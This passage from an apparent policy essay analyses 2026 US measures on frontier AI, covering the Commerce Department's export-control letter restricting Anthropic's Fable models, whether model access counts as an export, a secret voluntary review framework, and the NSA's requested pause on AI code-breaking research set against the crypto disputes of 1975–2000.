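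Before the letter was public, Just Security suggested that Commerce was relying on its power over weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it showed that Commerce had cited two other provisions.

One was section 744.22 of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve a military-intelligence purpose or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd basis for restricting every foreign national, since most come from countries the section does not cover. Commerce also did not say which military-intelligence uses it feared.

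The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It suits a new AI model better and does not depend on the user's country in the same way. But it also includes the notice and interagency process that the House members asked about. Kessler may be right that no review was necessary for an interim control, but no court has tested this.

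### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if Commerce could control the two models, it had to show that Anthropic exported them when a foreigner used them. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that export law might cover: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit the law best, since giving them to a foreign engineer in California would very probably count as a deemed export. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet, so a restriction on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff and almost none of its customers. It could also have blocked access to the model for some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

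Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and certain hacking tools are controlled. If a model explained to a user in Moscow how to build one, the explanation might need a licence. But Commerce restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and it did not name the controlled items those answers might help someone build. That left it with the third theory, that giving a foreigner access to a running model "releases" the model's technology.

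BIS's existing rules make that theory hard to defend. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable customer types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code.

BIS's treatment of software supports the same conclusion. The deemed export rule covers source code but excludes object code, the version a computer runs. A foreign national in the United States can therefore receive a working program in object code without a deemed export, even though the program does everything its source code specifies. A Fable customer gets less, because Anthropic keeps the program and sends only the results.

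BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service that the export regulations do not cover. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign users who reach controlled American technology over the internet. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the regulations already covered them. When BIS moved against Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in November, it required licences for the chips there rather than declaring that renting a chip over the internet was an export of the chip.

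The government's best reply is that an AI service differs from ordinary cloud software because a rival can copy it by using it. Through distillation, the rival can train its own model on the service's answers and eventually gain much of what made the original valuable. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of doing this.

Harvard Law Review answers that BIS doesn't treat object code as a release, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from it, so the possibility of laborious copying should not make access to a model a release either. But the regulations explicitly exclude object code, and they contain no similar exclusion for access to AI models. Distillation also seems to work well enough on a commercial scale that several companies have allegedly relied on it.

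But distillation takes millions of answers. That risk could justify restricting bulk collection, or customers Anthropic has reason to suspect, but hardly barring an accountant in Toronto from asking about a spreadsheet. Distillation can also transfer an ability without revealing the technology behind it, and the 2016 rule's test is whether the technology is revealed.

The Commerce Department therefore had a sound argument for keeping foreigners from obtaining the model weights, but a poor one for cutting off their access to the service, which was what nearly everyone affected lost.

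Other legal powers would also have had problems. Treasury Department sanctions already cover some cloud services to Russia, so they come closer to controlling access. But they rest on an emergency powers law in which Congress protected "informational materials", a term that may well include a model's written answers. The export regulations also exclude published software, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. That defence seems weaker than the argument about release, because Anthropic had let people use the models without giving anyone a copy.

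### The lawsuit

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It argued that access to a model over the internet is not a release under either the 2018 act or the regulations, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on these arguments. The withdrawal probably weakened the case, because judges usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer affects anyone. They sometimes continue if the government could easily repeat the action, as Commerce could. Until a court or Congress settles this, other AI companies have to assume that Commerce might send them a similar letter.

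### A voluntary review or a licence?

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary review framework that Trump had ordered in June. It had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know exactly which models it covered, who had access to the document, or whether a participating company could still share its model with a foreign government. The last question matters for Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

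The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* makes the same argument about the executive order. A company may legally decline the review, but the government has several ways to punish it for declining. Commerce can send another letter and take a model off the market within hours, and agencies can stop buying from the company.

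OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for this view. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI limited the release even though officials had not sent it a public order or finished the framework.

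The administration's formal answer is the clause in the June order disclaiming any licensing requirement. Trump also presented the order as a way of working with industry without "overly burdensome regulation". Sacks described the letter to Anthropic as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. On that account, the letter was an emergency measure, and other developers can learn little from it about how the review will work.

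The administration is right about the law, because the order sets no penalty for a company that declines the review, and a company can release a covered model without anyone's approval. The critics are more persuasive about what companies will do in practice, but their evidence comes mostly from a few weeks in June. It would be a clearer test if a leading company refused the review, released a model with strong cyber abilities and faced no retaliation.

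The comparison with licensing is also too generous to the framework in one respect, because a licence normally protects the company that holds it. A company that meets the published conditions can sell its product, and it can appeal if officials refuse. Anthropic worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but Commerce restricted the model three days after its release. Taking part in a review evidently did not guarantee that a model could stay on sale. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders also cannot tell whether it has the safeguards that courts expect of licensing systems that affect speech.

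### Secret rules for public products

Part of the secrecy around the review fits the "few high walls" principle well. If the NSA tests whether a model can carry out advanced attacks, its test questions may reveal which techniques the agency knows and which systems it considers vulnerable. If developers saw the questions, they could also train their models to do badly on them. The questions are a small, well-defined body of information that the government produced, so officials can classify them in the ordinary way.

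The rest of the framework consists of rules for companies to follow, and publishing them would not teach anybody how to attack a power station. A developer needs to know roughly what makes a model "covered", how long the government has to decide, and what happens if it declines or disagrees. Customers who build a product on a model need to know whether it might become unavailable.

Under NSDD-189, a university learns about any classification before it accepts a grant. The Atomic Energy Act is much harsher, but its definition of Restricted Data is public. In 2026 an AI company could spend months and a lot of money on an unclassified model, offer it openly to customers, and only then learn that the government objected. The nearest precedent is the Patent Office's secret list of sensitive subjects, though inventors usually receive secrecy orders before they have sold their inventions to millions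 of people.

The June letter restricted use of the product and did not protect a secret in the usual sense either. Anthropic's weights were on its own servers before and after the letter arrived, and Commerce did not order the company to guard them better. Anthropic's American researchers could still have published the methods behind the models, since the export rules exclude published information. Restricting use might be justified if a model is dangerous enough, but the principle offers little guidance on this, because Reagan's directive was about which research results scientists may share.

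The secrecy also makes it hard to keep the restrictions few. Agencies must mark the documents they classify, which lets the government count them, but outsiders cannot count the models that officials have quietly asked companies to delay or limit. They therefore cannot tell whether such requests remain rare. Congress could require the administration to publish the framework, the number of models reviewed and the general reasons for any restriction, while leaving the test questions classified.

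## What does the pause in AI code-breaking research show?

Officials can also restrict an AI company's work by asking. In the autumn of 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, asked three leading AI companies to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, and they reportedly agreed. This is the closest real case to a high wall around part of frontier AI research, because the request covered one narrow subject inside private laboratories.

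Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, medical records and military orders. Many encryption methods rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a model that is very good at mathematics might find a shortcut.

### From private reports to a public warning

Anthropic was still publishing such discoveries in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two algorithms. The attacks did not affect any system in use. The researchers had shown the work to the US government and industry partners before publishing it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

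Axios reported on 6 December, in an article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that AI companies had privately given officials more worrying news. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration had been discussing the problem with the companies since the summer, and asked them to pause the research. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

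*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) carries a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had stopped their code-breaking research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. Reuters gave no date for OpenAI, and Axios said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

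The public learned of the danger before it learned of the NSA's request. On 2 December the agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials added that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to upgrade. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) notes that the NSA did not say which systems the discoveries affected.

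People guessed at what they had not been told. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning to research on the post-quantum standards that Anthropic had published two days earlier, but the companies later said the two were unrelated. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. A US official felt the need to say that "Bank accounts are not being drained", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

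In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause, but said they were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

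### The rules under consideration

A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. These could include:

- US government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- a first look for the NSA at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking;
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

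Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements, which agency would police them, how widely they would apply or how anyone would enforce the clearances. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The agency would struggle to impose the rules under existing law. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover encryption, and a patent secrecy order requires a patent application. The Commerce Department could perhaps stop a company from sharing an unpublished finding with foreign staff, but it has no power under export law to stop Americans from doing the research. A contract would be the easiest way to impose the rules, but a company would have to agree to it.

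A "first look" might mean only that the NSA gets notice of a finding and time to respond, with the company still free to publish. If the NSA wanted a veto, and the government made that compulsory, courts would probably treat it as a prior restraint. The government would have a stronger case here than for suppressing a training method, because someone who read about a practical attack on the encryption that banks use might do serious damage within days, without buying chips or training a model. But a company's lawyers would certainly quote officials' statements that the present discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat.

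The companies have reasons to cooperate even without a legal duty. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model off the market in an evening. Axios reported that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. On 5 December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly reminded the companies of commitments they had made in a "White House Accord".

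### The dispute over academic cryptography, 1975–1982

The NSA had tried to restrain outside work on codes half a century earlier. According to the National Academies, the Corson panel's terms of reference gave cryptology and artificial intelligence as examples of fields it might examine. The panel's report has an appendix on cryptography. That appendix, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), traces part of the dispute to 1975, when a researcher with a National Science Foundation grant asked whether the NSA alone had the authority to fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for believing it did.

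The dispute became public in 1977. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was preparing a symposium with several important papers on encryption when it received a letter warning that the authors might face prosecution under arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would defend them if necessary, but the government took no action.

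In 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers wanted to sell. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how his invention worked. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

The NSA then turned to research funding. In 1980 it told the NSF that publishing the probable results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men seek NSA support. The NSF funded both projects, but required Adleman to submit any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording and negotiated its own. MIT said the requirement was unnecessary because it already sent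 its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.

A nine-member group that included the NSA's general counsel looked for a general solution. It considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the agency, but rejected the idea. Its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The group proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the agency's advice.

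By late 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers this way. It thought only two had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Davida, the group's only dissenter, had warned that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one. The NSA, by contrast, feared that the voluntary system might let through a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, and expected the danger to grow as private companies took more interest in the field.

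Wallerstein thought the scheme suited cryptography because the field was unusual. It had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the work and rarely found a problem. The National Academies panel concluded that the scheme would probably not suit other fields, but recommended considering it wherever the same conditions existed.

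The scheme stayed voluntary, and its limits were clear by the end of the decade. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it online. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA review of conference material among the practices that had provoked conflict with academics.

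The AI companies of 2026 resemble that small community in some ways. Very few organisations have the strongest models, and the NSA can still judge the results. But the volume of work no longer depends on the number of cryptographers, since a company can run many copies of a model at once. The NSA's fear of a blockbuster from private industry also looks much more reasonable now than in 1982.

### Export controls in the 1990s

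The next conflict was over encryption products. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so software companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and many sold foreigners a weakened version instead. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls and let officials with legal authority decrypt them, but hardly anyone bought it.

The controls failed mainly because the knowledge was already public. Programmers outside the United States could read the same papers and write their own software. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

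Businesses also needed strong encryption as they moved online. A National Research Council panel of academics, lawyers and computer entrepreneurs concluded in 1996 that arms control rules were "not adequate" for the security needs of an information society, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. The panel urged the government to relax them. Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger were challenging the licensing rules in court. The government removed most of the restrictions on commercial products in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weakened encryption that the restrictions had led to in the 1990s, which left their visitors open to attack.

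This history, which opponents of the NSA's new proposals often cite, fits the present case imperfectly. The 1990s export controls restricted tools for protecting information, which millions of people wanted and foreign companies could supply. The new rules would restrict the search for attacks, which has far fewer legitimate customers. The old controls also covered methods that anyone could look up, whereas only a few people seem to know the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

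### Is encryption a special case?

In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. His support is worth taking into account because the pause restricts his own company too. But OpenAI gives up less by pausing if its main American rivals also pause, and it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials. Altman also implied, by calling encryption special, that the government should not expect the same authority over the rest of AI research.

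The harm is easier to identify than in most AI research. One new code-breaking method could expose many systems at once, and upgrading their encryption would not protect messages intercepted before the upgrade. US adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). That information becomes less valuable to them the longer an attack stays secret.

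Critics such as the security expert Christopher Soghoian reply that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports him, although both are American, have similar resources and may not have found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right and Chinese laboratories are doing the same work, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the American lead. With the five-month gap measured in July, it would be about two-fifths. Neither figure for the gap measures skill at code-breaking, so China could be much further behind or already level.

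Defenders also need to know where their systems are weak. A 1981 report for the Commerce Department (held by the NTIA) warned that the vulnerability of civilian communications could become a growing threat to national security. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major technology companies and independent experts agreed that research controls would hurt national security.

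This argument is strongest for the new post-quantum standards. Governments and companies are about to spend years installing them, so it is much better to find a flaw now than in 2030. A broad pause could stop American companies from using their best models to look for one.

Requiring clearances could also exclude researchers the work depends on. The government often requires them for private employees on sensitive government contracts but, as Reuters noted, has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Some cryptographers at the companies are not American, and one source said they might have their own work classified and lose access to it. A clearance rule for a small code-breaking team would affect few employees, but losing one of the few people who understood a problem would badly hurt the team.

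Part of this disagreement comes from treating secrecy about known attacks and a halt to the search for new ones as the same restriction. Keeping the details of a known attack secret while people replace the vulnerable systems is ordinary practice in computer security. Stopping the search for further attacks keeps everyone in the United States, including defenders, from learning about them. Fear of theft could justify a short pause while companies improve their security, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have already tightened security around their most capable models. It is a weaker reason for an indefinite pause, because a rival could find an attack without stealing it.

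### Which of the five assumptions hold?

The "few high walls" principle was based on the assumption that the government pays for research and can therefore set the terms in advance. In this case, the companies used their own money, and the government set no terms in advance. The NSA asked them to stop partway through, after they had reported their progress.

Publication is still normal in cryptography, so this assumption mostly holds. Anthropic published attacks in July and again on 30 November, while its code-breaking research was reportedly on hold. A company that hides such a finding breaks with the field's custom and has to explain why, which is rarely true of a company that hides a training method.

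The assumption that the sensitive part is narrow and recognisable holds for a finished attack on a particular system, but it is much less reliable for the research that leads to one. Davida objected in his dissent that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and AI makes the separation harder. In late November, models were rumoured to be close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have wanted the answer for 55 years for reasons largely unrelated to spying, yet it could matter a great deal for encryption. Officials would have to decide whether such work needed a clearance. A company that limited its customers' use of a model would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to allow a student's question about prime numbers.

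A wall does seem able to hold for a while. The companies and the government kept their discussions secret for months, and the methods are still unpublished. But the repairs will take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. According to Otto, an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. If rivals are three to five months behind, secrecy might last long enough to protect the most important systems at the best-prepared companies, but it would end years before the slowest agencies finished. The December warning may have shortened that lead, because foreign researchers now know there is something to find.

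Whether openness does more good than harm depends on what becomes public. Publishing a complete attack before people can upgrade would probably do more harm. The NSA itself judged that the country would gain from knowing that a danger existed and how to respond. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wants the government to go further by briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, with NIST, the civilian standards agency, speaking publicly for the government. Without publishing an attack, the cryptographers could have told people in the first week of December which fears were groundless. The companies could also resume the research on isolated machines and give their findings to the people who maintain the affected systems, with a deadline for publication. That would preserve much more of the benefit of openness than a pause with no announced end.
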